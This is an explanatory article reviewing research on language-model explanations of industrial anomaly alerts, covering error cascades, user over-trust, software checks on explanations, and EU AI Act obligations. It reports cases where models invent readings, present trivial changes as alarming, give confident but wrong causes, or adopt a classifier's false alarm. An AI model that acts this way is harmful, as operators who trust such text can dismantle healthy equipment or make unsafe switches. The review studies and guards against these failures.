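The explanation is faithful because both sentences match the detector's output, but it is misleading because nothing is wrong with the pump. The mistake is in the detector, so better reporting can't correct it.

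An unfaithful explanation can still name the true cause. A model might output "There is debris in the impeller, because the outlet pressure has dropped" without having received a pressure reading. If a fitter then finds debris, the crew will probably trust the model more, even though the pressure drop it reported was made up.

### From a faulty meter to a dismantled pump

A written explanation is usually the last of several steps, each of which uses the previous result without checking it. For example, if a healthy pump's current meter reads too high, that error can pass through every step into the explanation.

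A detector raises an alert for a pump. The data are abnormal, but nothing is wrong with the pump, so the alert is a false warning about the pump. Feature attribution by squared error then assigns most of the anomaly score to flow, even though flow is normal. The language model receives "flow low, current high" and writes that there is probably debris in the impeller. It recommends starting the standby pump and opening up this one.

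A fitter spends the morning dismantling a clean pump while the plant runs without a spare. The meter still reads high, so the alert returns as soon as the pump restarts.

The operator saw only the final text, which was consistent because each step built on the one before. Errors can add up across these steps. As a rough example, suppose 30% of alerts are real, the attribution ranks the right signal first in 39% of those (the best rate in Fung and colleagues' tests), and the model then names the right cause 80% of the time. Only about 9% of the explanations (0.30 × 0.39 × 0.80) would be right at every step. This assumes, a little too pessimistically, that a later step never corrects an earlier mistake.

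Errors can also start in the language model. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) tested models that called validated software to decide, for instance, whether a cutting tool was worn. All the models had the same software, but their share of correct answers on six tasks ranged from 39% to 100%.

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), language models classified the cause of odd readings as the process, the instrument or the data connection. They were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for conventional detectors given the same evidence. With only the raw readings, the models were right in 5% to 41%, and two of them chose "instrument" nearly every time. The paper's own system therefore uses the detectors to identify the cause and a language model only to put the result into words.

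### A perfect trust rating

*AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, shows how much can depend on one wrong attribution. Its software, also called AXIS, explains alerts from a water treatment testbed. An autoencoder detects the anomaly, and an average of three attribution methods, which Fung and colleagues tested earlier, picks the component that contributed most. The software calculates how far that component's readings have moved and searches 230 documents about the plant and known types of cyberattack. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, then writes a summary with possible causes, consequences and remedies.

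Dutta compared a version that used a plain search with one that filtered the search by component and plant section. The second version also had the model infer the attacker's likely aims before it looked up attack techniques.

The main tests used eight attacks, which Dutta chose because the attribution had found the right component. An explanation could earn up to two points each for describing the component's function, the physical consequence and the attack technique. The filtered version averaged 5.0 out of 6 and took 16 seconds per explanation, while the plain version averaged 3.5 and took 12 seconds. Both cost less than a tenth of a cent per explanation.

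Six people with little or no experience of industrial control systems or security then rated explanations of three attacks from 1 to 5. Each person saw feature contributions and a plant diagram for all three attacks, with the plain version's text added for one and the filtered version's for another. Average confidence in understanding the problem rose from 3.0 without text to 4.5 with the filtered version, while mental effort fell from 3.5 to 2.3. Trustworthiness averaged 3.5 for the plain version and 5.0 for the filtered version, so all six people gave the filtered version the top mark.

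The explanations did not fully justify such trust. The filtered version received full marks for the physical consequence in only three of the eight attacks. In one it received none, which meant the description was wrong or invented. Nobody tested whether the six participants had understood the attacks correctly.

Dutta attributes the difference in trust to errors in the plain version, such as a wrong identifier for an attack technique. People without security experience would hardly have noticed such an error. The filtered version also produced about 40% more text, which may have made it more convincing. With only six ratings of each version, some of the difference could be due to chance.

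Dutta then tried another attack, and the attribution was wrong. The attacker manipulated two sensors, AIT-402 and AIT-502, to make the plant overdose a chemical. Their readings rose by 80% and 87%. Both sensors measure oxidation-reduction potential, which depends on how much oxidising chemical is in the water. The attribution instead pointed to AIT-201, which measures conductivity.

| Sensors given to the model | Main point of the explanation |
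|---|---|
| The two manipulated sensors | Possible malfunction or drastic change in the water's chemistry |
| Conductivity sensor only | Minor disturbance in the conductivity measurement |
| All three | Large chemical change, with the conductivity change unimportant |

Dutta calls the conductivity explanation a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. But much of the explanation matched the model's input. Conductivity had fallen slightly, and the model had no other reading. The model's error was to present a fall of 0.01% as important, even warning of possible "process failure".

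The model recovered with three sensors because the right two were among them. That won't always happen, since even a list of five signals often missed the manipulated one in Fung and colleagues' tests. Dutta's result also comes from a single attack. No participant rated the wrong explanation, so the study can't show whether the people who gave the filtered version a perfect score would have trusted the wrong one too.

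### Six changes out of six

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) examined wrong explanations of a wider range of faults. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993 that is a standard benchmark for fault detection. The plant has 41 measured variables and 12 that the controllers adjust. Fifteen of its built-in faults have known causes.

The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many variables in a few combinations of them. It raised an alert after six consecutive readings above a limit that normal readings exceed 1% of the time. Khan and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, if the readings are independent. Consecutive readings in a real plant are rarely independent, so the actual rate would be much higher.

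For each fault it detected, the software gave a language model a description of the plant and the six variables that had contributed most, with their changes from normal. The two models tested, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers), each had to propose three causes. They chose from a list of the 15 known causes in one test and had no list in another, to imitate a fault that nobody had seen before.

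| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, so that the model had something to explain | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Right cause among the three, with the list | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Right cause named first, with the list | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Right or related cause among the three, without the list | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous because it also accepted faults that the six variables couldn't distinguish from the real one. Three random picks from the list would have scored about 4 out of 11 on average. GPT-4o included the loss of raw material A among its three causes for each of the 11 faults. An operator who read only one of these reports couldn't have known that A appeared in all of them.

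The reports on Fault 10 show how a better explanation can be harder to doubt. The real cause was random variation in the temperature of another feed. Among other changes, the six variables showed 44% more A entering the plant and 10% more steam going to the stripper, a column that removes leftover raw materials from the product.

GPT-4o ranked the loss of A first, even though the flow of A had risen. Its suggested explanation was that the controllers were compensating for "a perceived loss", which by its own count explained only five of the six changes. o1-preview ranked a gradual slowing of the reaction first. Its explanation was that less raw material would react, so the controllers would supply more A and use more steam to remove the unreacted material. This explanation was wrong, although it accounted for all six changes.

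When o1-preview correctly diagnosed Fault 7, a loss of pressure in a feed line, it also concluded that the cause it named explained all six changes, so a cause that fits every reading may still be wrong. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the detector, because the six variables it selected for Fault 10 were not directly connected to the real cause. The model built a different explanation from those variables.

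The paper's examples of hallucinations come from GPT-4o, and most are causal claims without proper justification. For example, GPT-4o wrote of Fault 2 that a higher flow could carry more of component B into the reactor. Khan and colleagues call this nonsensical because the variable in question already describes what flows into the reactor. Operators may notice such loose reasoning, but o1-preview's wrong explanations contained much less of it.

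### Newer models on the same plant

Nobody appears to have repeated the FaultExplainer test with newer models. In the closest later work, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the same 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The models had to choose one of six conditions, including normal operation. Kim scored their diagnoses but not any explanations.

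On average, the models were right in 65% of runs, compared with 83% for a simple statistical classifier. When the models also saw the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose to 77%, so a plant that had the classifier would have done better to use it alone. One of the seven models matched the classifier's accuracy, with or without seeing its answer.

The models failed to use a correct classifier result more often than they adopted a wrong one. In 295 cases only the classifier was right, and the model kept a wrong diagnosis in 140 of them. In 99 cases only the model was right at first, and it switched to a wrong diagnosis in 15. In 14 of those 15, the plant was running normally and the model repeated the classifier's false alarm. An operator can therefore receive a false alarm even when the model alone would have diagnosed the data correctly.

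Individual models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the classifier's corrections but kept only 25% of its own right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers and accepted none of the corrections. Kim also told the models not to defer automatically to either source, which reduced harmful switches from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161.

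A well-written explanation can also be wrong. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026), one language model gave 5 out of 5 for quality to another's report on the same simulated plant, although the report named the wrong fault first. But the report gave its confidence as about 30% and listed the right fault as an alternative.

### Why readers believe a wrong explanation

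None of these tests measured whether people believed the wrong explanations. Experiments on other tasks suggest that many would.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had more than 1,500 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

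Explanations did not raise overall accuracy. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. For both beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The explanations in the drone study also did not help people reject wrong verdicts.

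The logic questions resemble written alerts most closely. The researchers prepared a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent case for it. A language model that receives the wrong sensor can produce a similar argument for a wrong explanation. Only 2% of participants said they had used the arguments to check the AI, perhaps because checking an argument was about as hard as solving the problem.

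Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second choice. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, presumably because they considered an alternative. But in the main experiment, participants were less likely to rate these two-sided explanations as useful.

An explanation's length can also persuade people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment was mainly about the readers.

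In one part of the experiment, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could be chance.

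Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to judge the content. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

Explanations that said "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better at recognising wrong answers, but they did not answer the exam questions more accurately. Similarly, an operator who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful has a good reason to check the pump before dismantling it, but still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

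A wrong explanation may also influence people who have already rejected it. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners at the Swedish network equipment maker Westermo assessed a language model's reports on why software tests had failed overnight. The practitioners warned that a plausible wrong cause could still misdirect an investigation after someone had put the report aside. One said that if the report described part of the system as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there".

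This was an opinion from a group discussion, not a measured effect, and a failed software test is far less urgent than a failing pump. But acceptance measures would miss the kind of harm it describes. An operator who rejects "debris in the impeller" counts as having resisted the wrong advice, even if reading in the same text that vibration is normal stops them from sending anyone to listen to the bearing.

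### When an explanation exposes the error

With book reviews, explanations had the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and may have learned to rely on it less after seeing a few clear errors.

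Some of the wrong industrial explanations also contained the evidence against them. AXIS's text reported a 0.01% change in conductivity, and an operator who noticed this might ask why there was an alert. GPT-4o attributed Fault 10 to a loss of A, although the readings showed 44% more A. Vaguer wording, such as "conductivity is abnormal" or "the supply of A is disturbed", would have hidden both problems.

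The Westermo practitioners found the evidence section among the most valuable parts of the reports because it pointed them to relevant log entries before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. They wanted direct links to those entries. Wrong timestamps made some entries hard to find, so readers who wanted to check the cause had to search the logs anyway.

Specific evidence also made language models less likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis suggested to them. In another of Kim's experiments, models diagnosed damaged bearings from vibration recordings and then received a wrong diagnosis from outside. They had either general statistics about the vibration alone or more specific evidence, such as a peak at 108.4 Hz, close to the 107.3 Hz that damage to the bearing's outer ring should produce. Among cases that a model had first diagnosed correctly with both kinds of evidence, specific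 evidence reduced switching to a wrong diagnosis by an average of 25 percentage points. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by section brought no such benefit. The experiment tested models rather than people, but a maintenance engineer could easily make the same comparison of frequencies.

An explanation is most likely to mislead when the reader couldn't have solved the problem alone, when checking it takes as long as solving the problem, or when the wrong cause fits everything on the screen. It is more likely to expose an error when it includes a specific figure and the reader knows what that figure should be. An operator who has run the cooling-water pump for ten years knows that its usual flow is 200 cubic metres an hour, and will probably question an explanation that calls this 7% too low. During an unfamiliar fault with other alarms sounding, the same person may lack the knowledge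 and time to question a written explanation, and will be most tempted to follow it.

The check also has to use a measurement that the original error hasn't affected. For the pump with the faulty current meter, that means reading the outlet pressure rather than a chart of motor current.

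## Ways to check an explanation before the operator relies on it

Software can check some statements in an explanation before the operator sees it, and the operator can check others against the plant. Software is faster and checks every alert, but it can only compare the explanation with the data and decisions it already has.

### Six rules for a written explanation

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, by the independent researcher Oleksandr Klymenko, describes such a check in detail. Conventional detectors determine why a reading departed from normal, and a language model on a local computer only puts their result into words. The possible results are a process change, an instrument fault, data-path corruption (something altered the value between the instrument and the monitoring software) and "undetermined". Data-path errors are easy to overlook. Klymenko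 has corrected several in open-source industrial software, where converting between number formats changed the value from a working instrument.

The language model receives a list of facts, including the decision, the evidence for it and the times. It also receives eight permitted next checks, two for each possible decision. It must reply with one structured record containing a cause, an explanation and a next check.

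Suppose the detectors have decided that the cooling-water pump's alert reflects a process change. The facts include a flow of 190 (expected 206) and a motor current of 54 (expected 51.6). The model chooses "read the outlet pressure" as the next check and writes:

> The pump's operation has changed. Flow is 190 m³/h against an expected 206, and motor current is 54 A against an expected 52.

Software then applies six rules to the record:

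| Rule | This explanation | A change that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Format: one record with all three fields | Complete | Leaving out the closing bracket |
| Cause: the one the detectors decided on | Process change | Instrument fault |
| Numbers: each one occurs in the facts, allowing for rounding | 190, 206, 54 and 52 | 51 instead of 52 |
| Next check: permitted for that cause | Read the outlet pressure | Recalibrate the current meter |
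| No contradiction: no sentence asserts another cause | None does | Adding "The current meter is faulty" |
| Length: at most 80 words | 23 words | Adding a page from the manual |

For the number rule, a number x written with d decimal places passes if the facts contain some number a such that

|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

The 52 has no decimal places, so it may differ from a number in the facts by up to 0.5. It passes because 51.6 is 0.4 away. If the model had written 51, the difference would be 0.6 and the explanation would fail. The rule also rejects some true statements, such as "Flow is 8% low" when the facts don't include the percentage.

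If the explanation breaks any rule, or the model returns no answer, the operator gets a fixed template instead. The template states the decided cause and what it means, the first two pieces of evidence, the times and the first permitted check. It always satisfies the six rules, so the operator never sees a text that breaks them.

The rules can't check meaning, however. "Flow is 206 m³/h against an expected 190" would pass even if the two values were swapped, because both numbers are in the facts and the rule doesn't check which is which. The rule against contradictions searches for set phrases, so it could miss a contradiction that is worded unusually.

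### What the rules let through

Klymenko tested the design on 260 incidents from simulations of a tank level and a heated vessel, 20 for each of 13 types of fault. Four small open models each wrote an explanation for every incident. One model did this twice, through two software frameworks, so there were 1,300 explanations in total.

Of these, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket. No model named a cause other than the detectors' or quoted a number that was missing from the facts. The test therefore shows that these models follow the rules when the instructions state them, but it can't show how well the rules catch such errors. A plant could find out by running the software on explanations that contain deliberate mistakes.

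An explanation can also pass while adding almost nothing. The smallest model wrote, for example, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process." Larger models used the evidence more often, but the largest took much longer:

| Model | Explanations that quoted a number from the evidence | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 0.2 s |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15% | 0.5 s |
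| Mistral, 7 billion | 45% | 0.6 s |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 65% | 15 s |

A fifteen-second wait is acceptable for most anomaly alerts. Klymenko suggests showing the template at once and replacing it when the model's text arrives, although operators may dislike text that changes while they are reading it. When the model's server failed, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 of them faithful. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. All four unfaithful explanations came from the smaller Qwen model, which wrote 20 of the 50. Three of them described a sensor that was growing noisier as one with a constant error, a mistake that could lead a technician to recalibrate a sensor with a loose connection. The overall share is high partly because some explanations were vague. Eight of the ten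 from the smallest model only restated the definition of the cause, so they cited no evidence that they could have misreported. Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, so an independent rating would be useful.

### When the decision is wrong

The detectors' decision was wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents (10%). Every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong decision, because the rules require explanations to match it. The operator would therefore have received a text that pointed to the wrong cause.

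Twenty of the 26 were instrument faults. Many were probably slow sensor drifts, which look just like slow process changes when the detectors have only one signal. In Klymenko's earlier benchmark, *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, the same method with one signal attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument. A second signal raised the method's overall accuracy to 99%, so adding a measurement would probably have prevented more wrong explanations than any improvement in the wording.

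All 260 incidents contained a real fault, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would write about a false alarm. The detectors raised 0.22 false alarms an hour on the artificial data, about five a day, and 3.6 an hour on recorded industrial signals with added faults. The four possible decisions don't include "nothing is wrong", so a false alarm comes with a cause and a recommended check unless the detectors return "undetermined".

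Using the language models to find the cause would have been less accurate. Even with the detectors' evidence, they were right in only 47% to 59% of incidents, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. They did worst on corrupted data, which the detectors identified in all 100 cases and the models in only 20 to 57. The models tended to attribute the problem to the instrument even when the evidence listed missing or impossible values.

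Klymenko tested only small models. Large commercial ones would probably do better, but not necessarily well enough to decide the cause. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested models on choosing maintenance actions from written rules. In May 2026 the best one scored 74% on the standard questions, 60% on a harder set, and about 48% on a test of whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes. The seven newer models that diagnosed the simulated chemical plant also did worse on average than a simple classifier. For now, there is a good case for letting a conventional program decide the cause wherever a plant has one with a known error rate.

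No operator took part in Klymenko's study, so it also can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision with the model's text than with the template.

### A second model as judge

A plant might use a language model for a second opinion on the cause and warn the operator when its answer differs from the detectors'. Klymenko's results suggest that this would be useless with models of this size. With the smaller Qwen model, the most accurate of the four, the detectors were wrong about as often when its answer differed from theirs (9 of 98 incidents, or 9%) as when it matched (17 of 162, or 10%).

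Judging a written explanation may be easier than diagnosing a fault. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested six models on 500 artificial series of measurements. Each series came with a question, such as whether there was an anomaly and how large it was, and three explanations. One was correct, one had the right idea but numbers off by up to 15%, and one was wrong.

The models first wrote their own explanations, which a human annotator marked. The models then picked the best of the three ready-made ones and separately labelled single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

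| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the correct one of three | Labelled a single one correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Guessing | – | 33% | 33% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models which often fail to write correct explanations can still reliably identify them. This overstates the ability of two of the six models, which labelled single explanations about as accurately as guessing would. Comparing the writing and identification scores also makes the models look better at identification than they are, because a guess is right a third of the time when there are three options but almost never when the question is open.

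The judges may also have relied on style. The correct explanations followed fixed templates, with openings such as "There is a clear anomaly", while the wrong ones were wordy and full of hedges. A model could often have told them apart without using the data. Fluent but wrong explanations of a pump alert wouldn't differ in style this way, so the figures may overstate how well the same models would judge real explanations.

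The most useful result for a plant concerns changes in how noisy a signal is, which Klymenko's unfaithful explanations mostly got wrong. None of the six models explained these changes correctly more than 4% of the time, but as judges they labelled between 35% and 72% of the explanations correctly. A judge could therefore catch some errors of meaning that a number rule misses. The rule is better for checking the numbers themselves, because it finds every figure that isn't in the facts and needs no second model.

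Even a mediocre judge can help if wrong rejections do little harm. If 8 of every 100 explanations are unfaithful, as in Klymenko's sample, and a judge classifies 72% of each kind correctly, it rejects about 6 of the 8 unfaithful explanations and 26 of the 92 faithful ones. The share of unfaithful explanations among those that remain falls from 8% to about 3%. The 26 needless rejections do little harm because the operator gets the template instead. The check requires a second model call, which took between 0.2 and 15 seconds on Klymenko's hardware.

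A judge that sees the same data as the writer will usually miss a mistake in that data. If the current meter reads too high, an explanation that accurately repeats the reading still deserves full marks for faithfulness. A judge can also be wrong about the cause. For example, a language model gave 5 out of 5 to a chemical plant report that ranked the wrong fault first.

### Checks by the operator

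If the detectors miss a faulty meter, only someone who can check sources outside the software's data can catch it. A display can make this easier in several ways. Nobody appears to have timed these checks in a control room, so the times below are estimates.

The easiest check is to compare the text with a chart of the raw readings beside it. An operator would see at a glance that the flow had fallen to 190, not risen to 206. Reading the chart should take a few seconds, much less than finding the same signals in another system. But having charts available doesn't make people check them. In the drone experiment, people with a dashboard accepted just as many wrong verdicts as people without one. Most of the dashboard's tools explained the detector's reasoning, so a plain chart of readings might do better. For the pump, the chart should include outlet pressure as well as flow and current.

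A list of several possible causes protects against a wrong first guess. For 4 of the 11 faults in the FaultExplainer test, the better model's first suggestion was wrong but a later one on its list was right. In the pilot study with beer reviews, people were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong if they saw the case for its second choice.

Checking three possible causes at ten minutes each could take half an hour, but a single check that distinguishes between them, such as reading the pump's outlet pressure, takes about a minute.

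The list of alternatives should come from the diagnostic program, because language models may shorten or pad it. In Klymenko's sample of 50, seven explanations of corrupted data named one kind of corruption when three fit the evidence. Another explained a single sudden step by listing every way an instrument can fail. Software could check that the text contains exactly the alternatives the program found, much as it checks the numbers.

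Sometimes the best answer is that the cause is unknown. The operator then has to search without a suggestion, which might take ten minutes. Suppose that a right suggestion saves those ten minutes, while a wrong one costs a fitter four hours on a clean pump. If p is the chance that the suggestion is right, naming a cause saves time on average only if

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 240

which means that p has to be above 96%. If the operator first makes a check that exposes a wrong suggestion after five minutes, p only has to be above 33%. The cheaper the check, the more tentative a useful suggestion can be.

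This calculation counts only working time, and a plant would also have to consider what happens if the cooling stops. The calculation needs a realistic value for p, which an anomaly score can't supply. A system can also overuse "unknown". Given only the raw readings, the Mistral model answered "undetermined" in 190 of 260 incidents and was right in only 5%. An explanation's wording has to preserve the uncertainty. One of Klymenko's explanations passed all six rules even though it called an undetermined case a sensor issue.

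The most demanding check is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the suggested cause. The screen could show only the readings until the operator has chosen a likely cause. An operator who already suspects that the current meter is faulty has a reason to question an explanation such as "debris in the impeller".

The evidence that making a first judgement helps is weak. Everyone in the drone experiment made one, but when it was right and the advice was wrong, participants with the chatbot kept it only 11% of the time. The experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without a first judgement, because it had no group that skipped this step.

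A first judgement also takes time on every alert, including the false ones. At a minute each, the 289 daily alerts in the earlier example would take nearly five hours. If the software grouped them into about 30, they would take half an hour. In an emergency, even one minute may be too long. It makes more sense to ask for one only before an expensive step that can wait, such as dismantling the pump.

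### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the plant to carry out.

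Article 14 also covers over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. Suppliers must provide the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. A sentence in the training material might largely meet this requirement, even if operators still accepted every wrong alert. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 prescribes no format for explanations and sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice.

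Much anomaly-alert software will probably fall outside the high-risk category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions that infrastructure software must meet to count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The software must be a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply. And the government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

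The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes software used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or efficiency. Any component whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever the supplier calls it.

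On the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline isn't, because independent safety systems remain in place. The page also treats anomaly detection for electricity grids as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it only finds anomalies for an operator to check. This line is hard to draw because most alerts in a grid control room could fit either description.

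A convincing explanation of a fault that doesn't exist could lead a grid operator to make the wrong switch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave out systems that warn a grid operator. One of the reasons given is that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage, but in the same example the operator switches loads in response to the warning. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

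The cooling-water pump's alerts would probably not be high-risk at a power station where ordinary alarms and automatic shutdowns protect the plant independently. They might be high-risk if the plant relied on them to warn of a loss of cooling.

Chemical works and refineries are not on the infrastructure list, but their software can still be high-risk. According to the European Commission's page *High-risk AI in regulated products*, this applies when the software is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an outside safety assessment. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of laws, which includes those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Machinery, which would normally include a motor-driven pump, is now treated separately. The July regulation requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to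 apply by 2 August 2028.

The same regulation postponed the main obligations for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies that replace a plant's language model every year will want to know whether that counts as a significant change.

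One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, on suppliers' quality management. The rest were still in development.

A plant whose alert software isn't high-risk still has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. The plant could, for example, show operators how many of last year's alerts were false and which explanations named the wrong cause.
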